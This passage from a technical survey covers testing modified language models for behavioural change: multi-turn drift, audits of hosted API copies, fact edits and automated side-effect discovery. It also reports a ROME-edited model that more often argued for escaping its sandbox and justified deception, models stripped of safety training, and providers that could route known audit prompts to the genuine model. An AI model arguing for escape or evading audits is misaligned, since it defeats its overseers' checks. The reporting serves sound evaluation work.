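| Llama-3.2-3B | 31% identical | 30% identical | 438 tokens |

If every token had the same independent chance of causing a split, agreement would have fallen to about 4 percent for TinyLlama and 5 percent for Llama. The 95 percent confidence intervals for the measured agreement start much higher, at 31 and 19 percent, so the simple calculation with 0.99^500 would badly underestimate agreement here.

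One likely reason is that some prompts lead early to a token where the top choices are nearly tied, while others rarely do, so most of the answers that will diverge have done so after a few hundred tokens. Another possible reason is that weak models become repetitive late in an answer, which leaves few uncertain tokens.

The test is limited to two small models and 50 problems, and the longer answers come from a different benchmark. On any one set of prompts, the share of identical answers can only fall as the answers get longer, so the result means that the fall was too slow to show up between these benchmarks. The same paper reports 10 to 15 points less exact agreement for reasoning models than for instruction-tuned models of the same size, which is hard to reconcile with its statement that those instruction-tuned models diverged on every GSM8K prompt.

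These findings are compatible with those of Chen and colleagues. Du and colleagues counted only whether two texts differed, so their count didn't reflect how bad an answer became after it split. Chen and colleagues measured what happened after the split, in models with a much larger disturbance than a change of 16-bit format causes. Developers need both measurements because an early split may be harmless and a late one may start a loop.

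### Drift over the turns of a conversation

Conversations give errors more chances to compound, but they also contain a lot of text that the model only reads. This is especially true of agents, which carry out tasks over many steps by calling software tools. *Mix-Quant* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that rounding errors made while a model reads a fixed input can't change that input, whereas errors made while it writes can change everything it reads later. For example, a wrong token may produce an invalid tool call, and the agent then has to continue from the result.

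They therefore used 4-bit arithmetic only for reading and kept 16 bits for writing. This largely preserved performance, while 4-bit arithmetic throughout caused a notable loss. The result fits the compounding explanation but doesn't prove it, since writing at 16 bits also makes each token choice more accurate. The result also suggests that a test in which the model reads a long transcript and picks one option may miss much of the damage.

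In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) measured how far models move from a conversation's original goal. At each turn, they gave the tested model and a reference model, GPT-4.1, the same conversation so far and computed the KL divergence between them. They averaged over the tested model's distribution, so the measure is most sensitive to things the tested model says that GPT-4.1 would not.

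The tested models were Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2 7B. In one task, they had to rewrite a passage over eight turns as exactly three bullet points, in a formal academic tone and within a word limit. The user's messages increasingly conflicted with these rules, for instance by asking for a personal anecdote. In the other task, the models played the customer in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations about shopping and flights.

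Divergence fluctuated around a level specific to each model and did not keep growing. In the customer-service task, reminders of the goal lowered average divergence for all three models. Their effect was less consistent in the rewriting task, where the estimated level for the 70-billion-parameter model rose slightly with reminders.

Dongre and colleagues attribute the leveling off to a restoring force, meaning that the higher the divergence at one turn, the more it tends to fall at the next. They fitted a line relating the change at each turn to the current level, and four of the six slopes they report lie between −0.96 and −1.25. But unrelated fluctuations around a constant level would also give a slope of about −1, because an average value usually follows an unusually high one. The data are therefore better evidence of a stable level than of a restoring force. One slope, −2.4, would imply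 swings that grow from turn to turn.

The study also doesn't show whether a modified model drifts from its base, because it uses GPT-4.1 as the reference. A modified model could move steadily away from its base while staying equally far from GPT-4.1. A developer can adapt the method by using the base model as the reference. This also avoids the problem that Llama and GPT-4.1 divide text into tokens differently, because a base model and its modified copy normally share a vocabulary.

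The adapted test still needs a noise floor. *Drift No More?* leaves that floor unclear because it reports GPT-4.1's divergence from itself as below 0.05 in one part and about 0.7 in another.

### Fixed transcripts and simulated users

A developer can test conversations by replaying complete transcripts, by sending a fixed script of user messages, or by letting another model play the user. Each choice fixes a different part of the conversation:

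| Method | Earlier assistant replies | User messages | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed transcript | Fixed | Fixed | Consequences of the modified model's own replies |
| Scripted user | Written by each model | Fixed | The user's reactions to what the model wrote |
| Simulated user | Written by each model | Written by another model | Small effects, and habits of real users that the simulator doesn't imitate |

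Replaying a transcript is teacher forcing applied to turns. Both models answer the same input, so the comparison is precise and it is easy to find the turn where they differ. But if a compressed model has started giving medication doses again, reading the base model's refusal in the first turn may lead it to decline a follow-up question. In a real conversation, it would have given the dose in the first turn and might have gone on to discuss doubling it.

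A multi-turn test can script the user's messages and keep the model's own replies in the conversation. *QuantiBias* (2026) tested quantized copies of Qwen3.6-27B for social bias this way, following the first answer with requests for a more concrete answer and then a summary. The share of answers that endorsed a bias changed between the first and third turns by nearly the same amount in every version, within 0.8 points of the change in the 16-bit model. This comparison includes only the 719 conversations that all four versions completed, so it can't reflect cases in which a version failed to finish. The benchmark also reports how often an endorsement at the first turn persisted and how often a new one appeared by the third, which an average would hide.

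*SemKV* (2026), by contrast, reports a loss of quality over several turns. The modification compressed the KV cache, which stores the results of a model's computations on earlier text. At 2.3 bits per stored value, quality across 90 paired conversations was slightly but significantly lower than with the full cache. The loss was largest in the task that relied most on the model's earlier replies, and it did not correspond to the number of tokens generated. Errors therefore probably passed from one turn to the next through the text itself.

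Long scripted conversations can also help distinguish an intended effect from damage that builds up alongside it. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) steered Qwen3-8B toward particular concepts and used the same 19 follow-up messages in every conversation. Over the 20 turns, the share of replies that expressed the concept rose from 95 to 98 percent, but the share that expressed it fluently fell from 93 to 80 percent. A developer who measured only the concept would have seen an improvement. They would also need to measure the unsteered model's fluency over the same 20 turns to attribute the loss of fluency to steering.

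Another useful control is to make the later requests on their own, since they may leave less room for a steered concept than the earlier ones. In *DIAL* (2026), the score for a steered concept fell from 1.13 at the second turn to 0.69 at the tenth, compared with about 0.16 without steering. Over turns 2 to 10, the score was 0.65 lower than when the same requests were made without the earlier conversation, so the conversation history weakened the effect.

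*From Passive to Persuasive* (2025) switches steering on or off partway through a conversation and compares all four combinations of steered and unsteered turns. If an unsteered model continues in the steered style, the earlier text is causing the effect. Developers could test any modification the same way, by having the base model continue a conversation that the modified model began, and vice versa.

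A simulated user can react to what the model writes. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) used an unsteered copy of the same model as the user. The simulated user questioned a steered assistant about a failure in 20 five-turn scenarios, and played a distressed person seeking support in 40 ten-turn conversations. The researchers counted sentences and short phrases that the assistant repeated from earlier turns. Such repetition rises in any long conversation because there is more text to repeat, so they reported the same figures for an unsteered assistant.

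The simulator can distort the result. In Dongre and colleagues' customer-service task, simulated customers matched their assigned goals and profiles better with reminders, so they were at least partly off task without them. If a simulated patient forgets to ask about the dose, both assistants will pass. A simulator may also be more patient than a real user and keep rephrasing a question until even a damaged model gives an acceptable reply.

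Simulated conversations have a higher noise floor because two runs of the base model can lead to different questions from the user and then to entirely different topics. The base model's comparison with itself therefore has to use the same simulator and settings as its comparison with the modified model. If the modified model makes an error in a simulated conversation, replaying the conversation up to the turn before the error, with the base model's replies in the history, can show whether the modified model still makes it.

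### Counting conversations

Turns in one conversation are not independent observations. If an assistant misunderstands the user at the second turn, that error may spoil the next eight. Counting them as eight separate failures makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

A standard approximation for the effective number of independent turns is the total number of turns divided by 1 + (k − 1)r, where k is the number of turns per conversation and r is the correlation between outcomes in the same conversation. With 40 conversations of ten turns and a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 3.7, so 400 turns carry about as much information as 108 independent ones. A confidence interval that treats all 400 as independent is only about half as wide as it should be. If all the turns in a conversation succeed or fail together, the effective number is 40.

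Giving each conversation one result, such as whether the assistant ever gave a dose, simplifies the analysis. The base and modified models should start from the same openings so that their conversations form pairs. Conversations that start from the same prompt are not independent, so *QuantiBias* groups results by prompt when it computes confidence intervals.

An equivalence margin has to use the same unit as the rates being compared, whether that is turns or conversations. Suppose the base model gives a dose in 1 percent of turns and the modified model in 2 percent. If turns were independent, at least one dose would appear in 18 percent of the base model's 20-turn conversations and 33 percent of the modified model's, so a difference of one point per turn would become about 15 points per conversation.

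Conversations take a lot of compute to generate, and a small sample can show equivalence only within a wide margin. Suppose the result changes in 20 percent of paired conversations, with equal numbers of gains and losses. Under the TOST formula given earlier, 40 pairs provide 80 percent power only for a margin of about 21 points or more. A margin of 5 points requires about 685 pairs.

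## Testing from sampled text alone: hosted copies of open models

Many people use open models by sending prompts to a provider, a company that hosts the model, returns text and charges by the token. The provider may have compressed the model to save money, or introduced a bug without noticing. Karvonen and colleagues cite a comparison by Moonshot AI, which develops the open model Kimi K2. Some providers' copies were only 61 to 72 percent similar to the reference on coarse statistics of how the model called software tools.

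If the provider returns only text, the customer can't compare next-token probabilities. They can instead sample answers from the published weights (the base model) and from the provider, then use a two-sample test to decide whether both sets could come from the same distribution. Counting how often each answer occurs doesn't work, because two 50-token answers to an open-ended request are hardly ever identical, so the test needs a way to score how similar two different texts are.

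### Maximum mean discrepancy on eight short answers

If both sets of answers come from the same distribution, an answer should resemble those in the other set as much as those in its own. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far the two sets depart from this, using a kernel, which is a function that scores the similarity of two texts. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses a string kernel that counts the positions at which two texts have the same token.

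Suppose we ask for the weather in two words, four times from each source:

| Base model | Provider's copy |
|---|---|
| Cold, wet | Warm, wet |
| Cold, wet | Warm, dry |
| Cold, dry | Warm, dry |
| Cold, windy | Warm, windy |

Any two of the base model's answers share their first word, and one of the six pairs also shares its second, so the average similarity is 1 + 1/6, or about 1.167. The provider's answers have the same average. Between the two sets, no first words match, and the second words match in 5 of 16 pairs, an average of 0.3125. The estimated MMD adds the two averages within the sets and subtracts twice the average between them:

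1.167 + 1.167 − 2 × 0.3125 ≈ 1.71

A permutation test shows whether 1.71 is more than chance would produce. If the source of an answer makes no difference, every way of dividing the eight answers into two sets of four is equally likely. There are 70 such divisions, and their average MMD is zero. Only two reach 1.71, the real one and the same one with the sets swapped, so the p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03. With larger samples, the test uses a few hundred random divisions instead of all of them. With several prompts, it compares only answers to the same prompt and averages over the prompts.

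The MMD with this kernel ignores how tokens combine, because it is the sum, over all positions, of the squared differences in how often each token appears there. Suppose one model answers "Cold, wet" half the time and "Warm, dry" the other half, while another splits evenly between "Cold, dry" and "Warm, wet". Each word is equally common at each position, so the true MMD is zero, although the two models never give the same answer. Some other kernels can detect every difference in principle, but they tend to need far more samples.

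### Eleven of 31 endpoints

Gao and colleagues first tried the test on changes they had made themselves. They asked five Mistral and Llama models for 50-token continuations of 25 short Wikipedia extracts. The modified copies stored their weights at lower precision or added a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that lets a provider recognize its own text. With about 10 samples per prompt, the test's median power to detect these changes was 77.4 percent. Its power was much lower for 16-bit copies of models with 32-bit weights, but this matters little because few customers would object to those copies.

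They also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on code and tested it on the Wikipedia extracts. Even after one pass through 1,000 training examples, the test detected the change more than half the time. Full fine-tuning on code therefore had measurable side effects on the model's output for unrelated text.

A summer 2024 study audited 31 endpoints, each a particular Llama model at a particular provider, for less than a dollar per audit. Because running a model at 16-bit precision is an ordinary engineering choice, the study flagged an endpoint only if its output differed from that of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions of the published weights. It flagged 11. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and on the Wikipedia task the output of its Llama 3 8B was about as far from that of the published weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo's was.

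A flagged copy isn't necessarily worse. On programming problems, MMD explained only about 39 percent of the variation in accuracy differences between endpoints. One of the three researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, a provider whose endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses this connection. Its code and a million of its completions are public.

### Weak power and a missing space

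In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found the MMD test less effective. Against 8-bit copies, its power stayed below 0.2 for the smaller models and was usually close to 0.05, the test's false alarm rate. This is consistent with the earlier median, which covers several models and kinds of change and can be high even if the test misses some of them.

The test did better on larger models, but its power fell to about 0.05 when the researchers simulated a provider that sends only a fifth of its requests to the 8-bit copy. Mixing in a share s of altered answers multiplies every difference in token frequency by s. MMD squares those differences, so with a fifth of the traffic it falls to a twenty-fifth, and detecting the copy takes roughly 25 times as many samples.

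Cai and colleagues also warn that tests can raise false alarms when copies of a model run on different inference frameworks, the programs that run a model. At temperature zero, no provider's output exactly matched their own on any of 100 prompts. Their evidence for false alarms with MMD is weak. They cite a large distance that Gao and colleagues measured for Together AI, but Together AI had announced that it quantizes its models, and its endpoints passed the test anyway.

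*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports a clearer false alarm. The MMD test flagged Hugging Face's copy of Mistral 7B in every trial because Hugging Face left out the space at the start of each answer. The researchers compared texts character by character, so the missing space shifted every other character out of place. When they restored it, the detection rate fell to 21 percent, not far above the 14 percent they got from their own copy on different hardware.

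### The rank-based uniformity test

Zhu and colleagues propose a test of how typical the provider's answers would be for the base model. The tester sends each of 100 ordinary user prompts to the provider once and to a local copy of the base model 100 times. The local copy then scores all the answers. At each token, it ranks the whole vocabulary from most to least likely, and the tester records the rank of the token the answer used. The score is the average logarithm of these ranks, so an answer made of unlikely tokens scores high.

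For each prompt, the tester then computes the share of the base model's 100 answers that score lower than the provider's answer, breaking ties at random. If the provider runs the base model, this share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the provider's copy is more erratic, the shares cluster near 1. The standard Cramér–von Mises test measures how far the 100 shares are from being evenly spread.

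The table shows power averaged over all possible proportions of substituted traffic, from none to all. An unchanged model would get about 0.05.

| Substituted copy | Rank test | MMD |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 |

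The rank test does somewhat better on 4-bit copies, and both tests largely miss 8-bit copies. Both were limited to 100 requests to the provider, less than half as many as Gao and colleagues used. The rank test also needed 10,000 answers from the local copy, so it saves on the provider's bill but only works for someone who can run the model. Both tests readily detected hidden instructions telling the model to ignore its safety rules. Such instructions change the text far more than rounding does.

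### Audits in 2026

*Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying et al., 2026) audited seven services that host a DeepSeek model, including DeepSeek's own. The researchers sent each of 12 fixed prompts many times, counted the one-token answers and estimated each service's KL divergence from DeepSeek's published probabilities. The estimate for DeepSeek's own service was −0.0007 nats, which is within error of zero. The estimates for the other six ranged from 0.12 to 0.57 nats, and the test rejected all six.

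These differences are large compared with the KL of 0.0023 for the copy of Qwen3-8B that counted as distribution-lossless, though that was measured on different text. Yet the estimates had little detectable relation to the services' accuracy on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. With only seven services and 12 prompts, a moderate relation could easily have gone unnoticed. The p-values assume that repeated requests are independent, which may not be true if a provider sends them all to the same machine.

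A single audit can miss a service that is only sometimes altered, so Wu and colleagues also collected 20 longer texts from each service and measured how far each text deviated from what is typical of the official model. StreamLake had the smallest median deviation of the seven providers, but its 95th-percentile deviation was about twice that of the official service.

Continuous monitoring needs a cheaper test. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) looks for prompts on which the model's output still varies between tokens at low temperature, because a tiny change in the weights can then change which token is most likely. The method detects changes at a thirtieth of the cost of the next best text-only method. Monitoring is cheaper still if a provider reveals token probabilities, and *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 endpoints for more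 than four months. Both methods compare an endpoint with its own past, so they also work for closed models, but they can't show whether the endpoint served the right model to begin with.

*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) recommends a two-sample test before anyone claims that two providers serve the same model. Passing the test only weakly supports that claim, because there may have been too few samples to detect a difference.

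### With enough samples, every copy fails

Too many samples cause the opposite problem, because a test of exact equality can then reject a copy over a difference few users would care about. Suppose the base model answers yes to a question 50 percent of the time and a copy does so 51 percent of the time. The test will usually pass the copy with a few hundred answers from each model, but will reject it 80 percent of the time with about 39,000 from each.

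Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *CertClaim* how this affects honest providers of coding agents. They ran Qwen3.5-27B in nine configurations that a provider might legitimately use, such as different system prompts or reasoning switched on or off. All six published tests they tried wrongly flagged the honest provider in at least one configuration, and the MMD test and the rank test did so in every audit when reasoning was off. When they used their own measures of agent behavior with only the default configuration as a reference, the false positive rate rose from 24 to 37 percent as the audit grew fourfold. Miao and Huang (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, also found that configuration changes can lead tests to reject an unchanged model.

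A wider tolerance didn't help, because three of the legitimate configurations moved the agent's behavior further from the default than a 4-bit copy did. A tolerance wide enough to accept them also accepted the 4-bit copy. Lu and colleagues instead list the permitted configurations in advance and reject a provider only if its output fits none of them, much as Gao and colleagues had accepted both 32-bit and 16-bit weights. Their method combines several kinds of evidence. It kept false accusations within the 5 percent limit in all 18 settings, while the MMD test did so in one. The new method still missed some blends of the model Devstral with its predecessor.

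Someone has to decide what goes on that list, and others may disagree. A customer who pays for a reasoning model may not agree that switching reasoning off is harmless. Karvonen and colleagues faced a similar choice when one inference framework changed a model's output about as much as storing its KV cache in 8 bits did. They left that framework out of their honest runs and say users must decide which differences count.

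### Betting on one property at a time

Richter and colleagues avoid part of the problem by testing a single property, such as toxicity. A program scores each answer from 0 to 1 for that property, and the test compares the two models' score distributions. The tester sets a tolerance ε for how far the distributions may differ, and can stop the test at any time without raising the false alarm rate.

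The test works like a series of bets that the model has changed. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1. For each prompt, both models answer, and the scoring program gives the base model's answer a score b and the modified model's answer a score b′. A small neural network φ, trained only on earlier rounds, turns each score into a number between −½ and ½. The bettor's wealth is then multiplied by

(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε

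The distance between the models is the largest average value of φ(b) − φ(b′) that any permitted network could achieve. If the distance is at most ε, the numerator averages at most 1 + ε, which is at most e^ε. The multiplier then averages at most 1, so the bettor can't expect to gain. By Ville's inequality, the chance that wealth in such a game ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore check after every prompt and declare a change as soon as wealth reaches 20, with at most a 5 percent risk of a false alarm.

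Suppose the network has learned to score toxic answers −0.2 and all others +0.2, and the tolerance is zero. When only the modified model's answer is toxic, wealth is multiplied by 1.4. When only the base model's answer is toxic, wealth is multiplied by 0.6. Otherwise it stays the same. If the two cases are equally common, the factors average 1. If the modified model gives the only toxic answer on 10 percent of prompts and the base model does on 2 percent, wealth grows by about 2.3 percent per prompt and reaches 20 after roughly 130 prompts. With a tolerance of 0.01, reaching 20 takes about 220 prompts.

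For the toxicity experiments, Richter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B to remove their safety training, saving ten versions of each during the process. With zero tolerance and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the least changed versions of Llama almost 80 percent of the time. It needed fewer prompts to detect the more strongly changed ones. When they compared each model with itself on up to 4,000 prompts, the false alarm rate stayed below 5 percent.

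They then trained five versions of Llama, each on a different group of ordinary tasks, and set the tolerance at 0.0038, the distance produced by a change of sampling settings alone. With 4,000 prompts, the test flagged all five versions every time. The most toxic version had been trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences. It was more toxic than a version of Llama deliberately trained to refuse less, although its own training was not meant to increase toxicity.

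For translation, the tolerance was how much Llama's scores change when the prompt includes a few worked examples. The researchers compared Llama with Aya-23-8B, a model built for many languages, and the test found a difference in nearly all of 32 runs after only 100 samples. This was an easy case because Aya's average score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation, was 0.297, while Llama's was 0.168 without the worked examples and 0.177 with them.

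The burden of proof is the reverse of that in TOST, so passing the test does not show that a model is unchanged. Opposite changes can also cancel, as in a net delta. If a modified model becomes toxic on some prompts and stops being toxic on the same number of others, the distribution of scores stays the same and the bettor gains nothing.

### A tolerance taken from rewording

Richter and colleagues borrowed their tolerances from changes that users already accept, such as a different sampling setting. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, apply the same idea to the wording of a prompt. They asked Llama 3 8B "RA Fisher was a statistician. Was he great?" and got a yes about 87.0 percent of the time. With "R.A." in place of "RA", it was 94.8 percent. About 210 answers to each version are enough to detect a difference of that size with 80 percent power. (The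 paper gives the second question in two forms, one of which ends "Was he a great man?", so the dots may not explain the whole difference.)

The proposed test starts from a set of rewordings that the user considers equivalent. It estimates the share of yes answers for each rewording and for the question under test, and reports a difference only if the tested question's share differs from all the others by more than some threshold. Using more rewordings covers more harmless variation but makes real differences harder to detect, because one of the estimates is more likely to fall near the tested question's share by chance. The method so far handles only yes-or-no answers.

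Acharyya and colleagues compare questions put to one model, but a developer could adapt the test to compare two models. If the base model answers yes 87 to 95 percent of the time, depending on how a question is worded, a modified model that answers yes 90 percent of the time would pass, and one that answers yes 70 percent of the time would fail.

This kind of tolerance has a serious drawback, because the more the base model's behavior varies with wording, the more a copy can differ from it and still pass. Suppose an assistant is meant to decline requests for medication doses, and the base model does so between 80 and 100 percent of the time, depending on the wording. A copy that declines only 80 percent of the time would pass, though it may give a dose in one answer out of five. The base model's variation under rewording may already be unacceptable, so it is a reasonable guide for matters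 of style, but not where an error does harm.

### Prompts not sampled and properties not scored

A compressed copy that has started giving doses could pass all of these tests. The Wikipedia extracts used as prompts contain no requests for doses. Even if they did, a toxicity score wouldn't detect the change, because an answer that recommends 400 milligrams isn't toxic. Richter and colleagues acknowledge that their test is not designed for highly isolated changes, and that no reliable scoring program exists yet for some behaviors, such as deception. MMD and the rank test don't need a scoring program, but they weigh all differences in the text equally, so a few answers containing doses would hardly affect the result.

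A dishonest provider that recognizes the prompts of a known audit can also send those to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. The rank test makes this harder by using ordinary user prompts, but Zhu and colleagues have not tried it against a provider that knows how it works. Customers can reduce the risk by drawing test prompts from their own recent traffic, which a provider can't easily tell apart from normal use. These prompts also cover the requests the customers care about.

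## Fact edits and unlearning: side effects that fixed benchmarks missed

Unlike compression, editing a fact or making a model forget a book is meant to change some answers. Researchers in both fields have built benchmarks of fixed questions about the target and a few related subjects. These benchmarks can detect the side effects that their designers anticipated.

### What a rank-one edit changes

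*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a widely used editor that changes one weight matrix in the model. Each layer of a transformer contains a small network whose last step multiplies a vector k by a matrix W, and ROME treats W as a lookup table. The key k represents the subject the model has just processed, such as the Space Needle, and the value Wk contains the information retrieved about that subject.

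Suppose we want the model to place the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle. ROME averages the keys that the layer computes for "Space Needle" after 50 short random texts, which gives k\*. It then searches for a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing how the model continues "Space Needle is a". Finally, it replaces W with

Ŵ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

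where C summarizes the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text. The added matrix is a product of two vectors, which is what "rank one" means. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*, so the edited subject gets its new value. For any other key k, the output moves by a fraction s of the same shift:

s = (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The formula keeps these changes as small as possible overall, but s is rarely zero. If the key for another Seattle landmark has an s of 0.2, that landmark gets a fifth of the push toward Paris, and so does any unrelated text whose key happens to overlap as much.

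### What locality scores measure

Editing papers usually report whether the edit worked, whether it holds when the question is reworded, and whether other facts stayed the same (locality). To test locality, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false facts to insert. Each comes with questions about neighboring subjects for which the old answer is still true. For example, if an edit moves a Seattle landmark to Paris, the questions are about other landmarks in Seattle. The edited model passes a question if it gives "Seattle" a higher probability than "Paris".

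The choice of questions matters a great deal, as these scores for GPT-2 XL show:

| | Unrelated facts (zsRE) | Neighboring facts (CounterFact) |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 24.2% | 78.1% |
| ROME | 24.2% | 75.4% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 23.2% | 40.4% |

Fine-tuning a model to change one fact seriously damages its recall of neighboring facts, but looks nearly harmless on zsRE, an older test set that checks one unrelated fact per edit. Meng and colleagues conclude that the zsRE score is not a sensitive measure of damage, because an edit's side effects are most likely to fall on related subjects.

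The neighborhood score can miss side effects too, because it compares only two probabilities. Suppose an edit lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 90 to 3 percent and raises that of "Paris" to 2 percent. The model still passes, although it now says something else 95 percent of the time. The score also covers only short factual completions. When 15 volunteers compared longer texts, they found ROME's somewhat less fluent than those from a constrained form of fine-tuning, although the two methods had nearly equal automatic fluency scores.

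### A thousand edits

These gaps in testing matter more as edits accumulate. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence*, made 1,000 edits in sequence to Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Three of the five model-editor combinations fell to chance on MMLU, while edit success stayed at 100 percent and locality looked normal.

It is hard to predict which combinations of editor and model will fail. MEMIT, a successor to ROME that can write many facts at once, lowered Qwen's MMLU score by about 2 points but ruined Mistral. AlphaEdit, an editor designed to protect unrelated knowledge, ruined Qwen. Yet in *Beyond Memorization* (2025), AlphaEdit preserved most general abilities after 100 medical edits, while MEMIT reduced Llama models' GSM8K scores to zero. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang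 and colleagues, 2026) links such collapses to repeated edits, which gradually disrupt a few dominant directions in the weight matrices.

Running MMLU would have exposed these collapses, but Anand also found damage that MMLU missed. With one gently tuned editor, Qwen scored 62.75 percent on MMLU both before and after the 1,000 edits. Anand then showed the model passages that agreed or disagreed with facts it had learned, none of which the edits had touched, and measured whether its answers followed the passage or its memory. In the quarter of cases where the model was most confident, the error rate rose from 21.7 to 34.2 percent. Accuracy at answering questions from retrieved documents fell from 59.2 to 47.1 percent, on a deliberately hard test that gave the model a correct, an outdated and a misleading document for every question. Random weight changes of the same size barely affected the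 model's judgment of passages, so the damage came from the edits rather than from disturbing the weights alone.

The identical MMLU scores are weaker evidence than they look. Every MMLU score in the paper is a multiple of 1/400, which suggests a test of 400 questions. With a test that size, even if only 10 percent of the answers switched between right and wrong, the 90 percent interval for the net change in accuracy would extend about 2.6 points each way. Scoring the model on fixed text would have shown the problem immediately, because its perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 9.8 to 29.0, a loss of about 1.1 nats per token.

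### Letting a model propose the differences

All of these tests depend on someone guessing what might have changed. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) presents a pipeline that uses a language model to propose the differences instead.

The pipeline sorts a bank of prompts into groups by topic. Both models answer the prompts in free text of up to 112 tokens. For each group, GPT-5 reads 20 answers from each model and describes how they differ in about 100 words. A cheaper model then judges one answer to a new prompt from the same group. It sees the description but not which model wrote the answer, and it scores from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of the base model.

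If the description captures a real difference, the base model's answers should score higher. The AUC measures this as the probability that a random answer from the base model scores above a random answer from the modified one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The pipeline validates a description if its AUC is significantly above 0.5.

With 135 groups, about seven descriptions would pass the 5 percent threshold by chance, so the researchers use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false discoveries among the validated descriptions to 5 percent. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05 × i/135, where i is its position in the list. Every description up to that position passes. A lone discovery needs a p-value below about 0.0004, but if 41 descriptions pass, the 41st needs only 0.015. This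 is less strict than dividing the threshold by the number of claims, and about two of the 41 may be false. The whole process costs about 9 cents per description.

Pope and colleagues checked that the pipeline finds a known change by comparing Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with the same model instructed to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a Hindu or someone interested in music. They tested 36 personas four times each, using only prompts about the other 35 personas. In every run, at least one validated description matched the injected persona, and on average 65 percent of the prompt groups produced a match. The rate ranged from 10 percent for opposition to LGBTQ rights, which the model seemed reluctant to express, to 88 percent for a desire to influence the world.

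One match in 35 is a lenient standard, especially since the model that judged matches agreed with human raters only 77 to 83 percent of the time. (Two human raters agreed with each other 77 percent of the time.) The injected change was also large, with an average AUC of 0.94, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the pipeline would detect a slight side effect.

### Ten edits and a drift toward Albania

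Pope and colleagues then tested three real modifications on three prompt banks. One bank asks whether the model would make certain statements about personality and values. Another, BOLD, consists of the openings of Wikipedia sentences, many of them about people, and the third, TruthfulQA, has questions that invite common misconceptions. The table shows the average number of validated differences over three runs:

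| Modification | Persona statements (135 groups) | BOLD (50 groups) | TruthfulQA (15 groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25 | 13 |
| Llama 3 8B, ten fact edits | 41 | 37 | 13 |
| Llama 2 7B, Harry Potter unlearning | 0 | 10 | 1 |

The ten edits used ROME to change obscure facts. One changed the place where Abel Seyler lived when he died to Tirana, another changed Mohammad Naseem's to Tajikistan, and a third changed the year the Soviet Kh-58 missile entered service to 1980. Accuracy on the new answers averaged 98 percent for both the original and reworded questions. Locality averaged 80 percent, which suggests some spillover but doesn't show what kind.

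Scores on the fixed persona benchmark, which compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", shifted by only about 0.015 on average across the 135 traits. The free text changed much more. When a prompt opened a sentence about an entertainer, the base model usually listed films and television roles, while the edited model often described the same person as an exile, a political prisoner or the winner of a human rights award, with ties to Albania or the USSR. The judge distinguished the two models on these prompts with an AUC of 0.88. Answers on many other subjects also drifted off topic to Belarus, Albania and the Soviet Union, and replies to the persona prompts often became questionnaires with rating scales and diagnostic labels.

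The researchers suspect that the subjects came from the edited facts and that the questionnaires came from the edits' question format. That seems plausible, although none of the ten edits mentions Belarus. One could test it by making ten edits with Brazilian answers and checking whether the drift moves to Brazil.

They also report a change in ethical tone, with the edited model more likely to justify harm or deception. On prompts about escaping a sandbox (a restricted environment for testing AI), the base model discussed sandboxing as a safety tool. The edited model more often called it imprisonment and argued for escape, though its yes-or-no score had moved by only 0.011. The evidence for this change is much weaker than for the Albanian drift. The AUC was 0.58 on these prompts and 0.49, no better than guessing, on prompts from other groups.

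Validation also applies to each description as a whole. If a judge recognizes the edited model by its clinical tone, a clause about ethics in the same description also passes. GPT-5 wrote the final list of themes from the validated descriptions, and nobody tested the themes separately.

The counts also depend on which model is the judge. For the edits, the average number of validated differences per prompt bank was 29 with the original judge, and 14 and 17 with two other models. But the three modifications ranked in the same order with all three judges.

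### What the prompt bank leaves out

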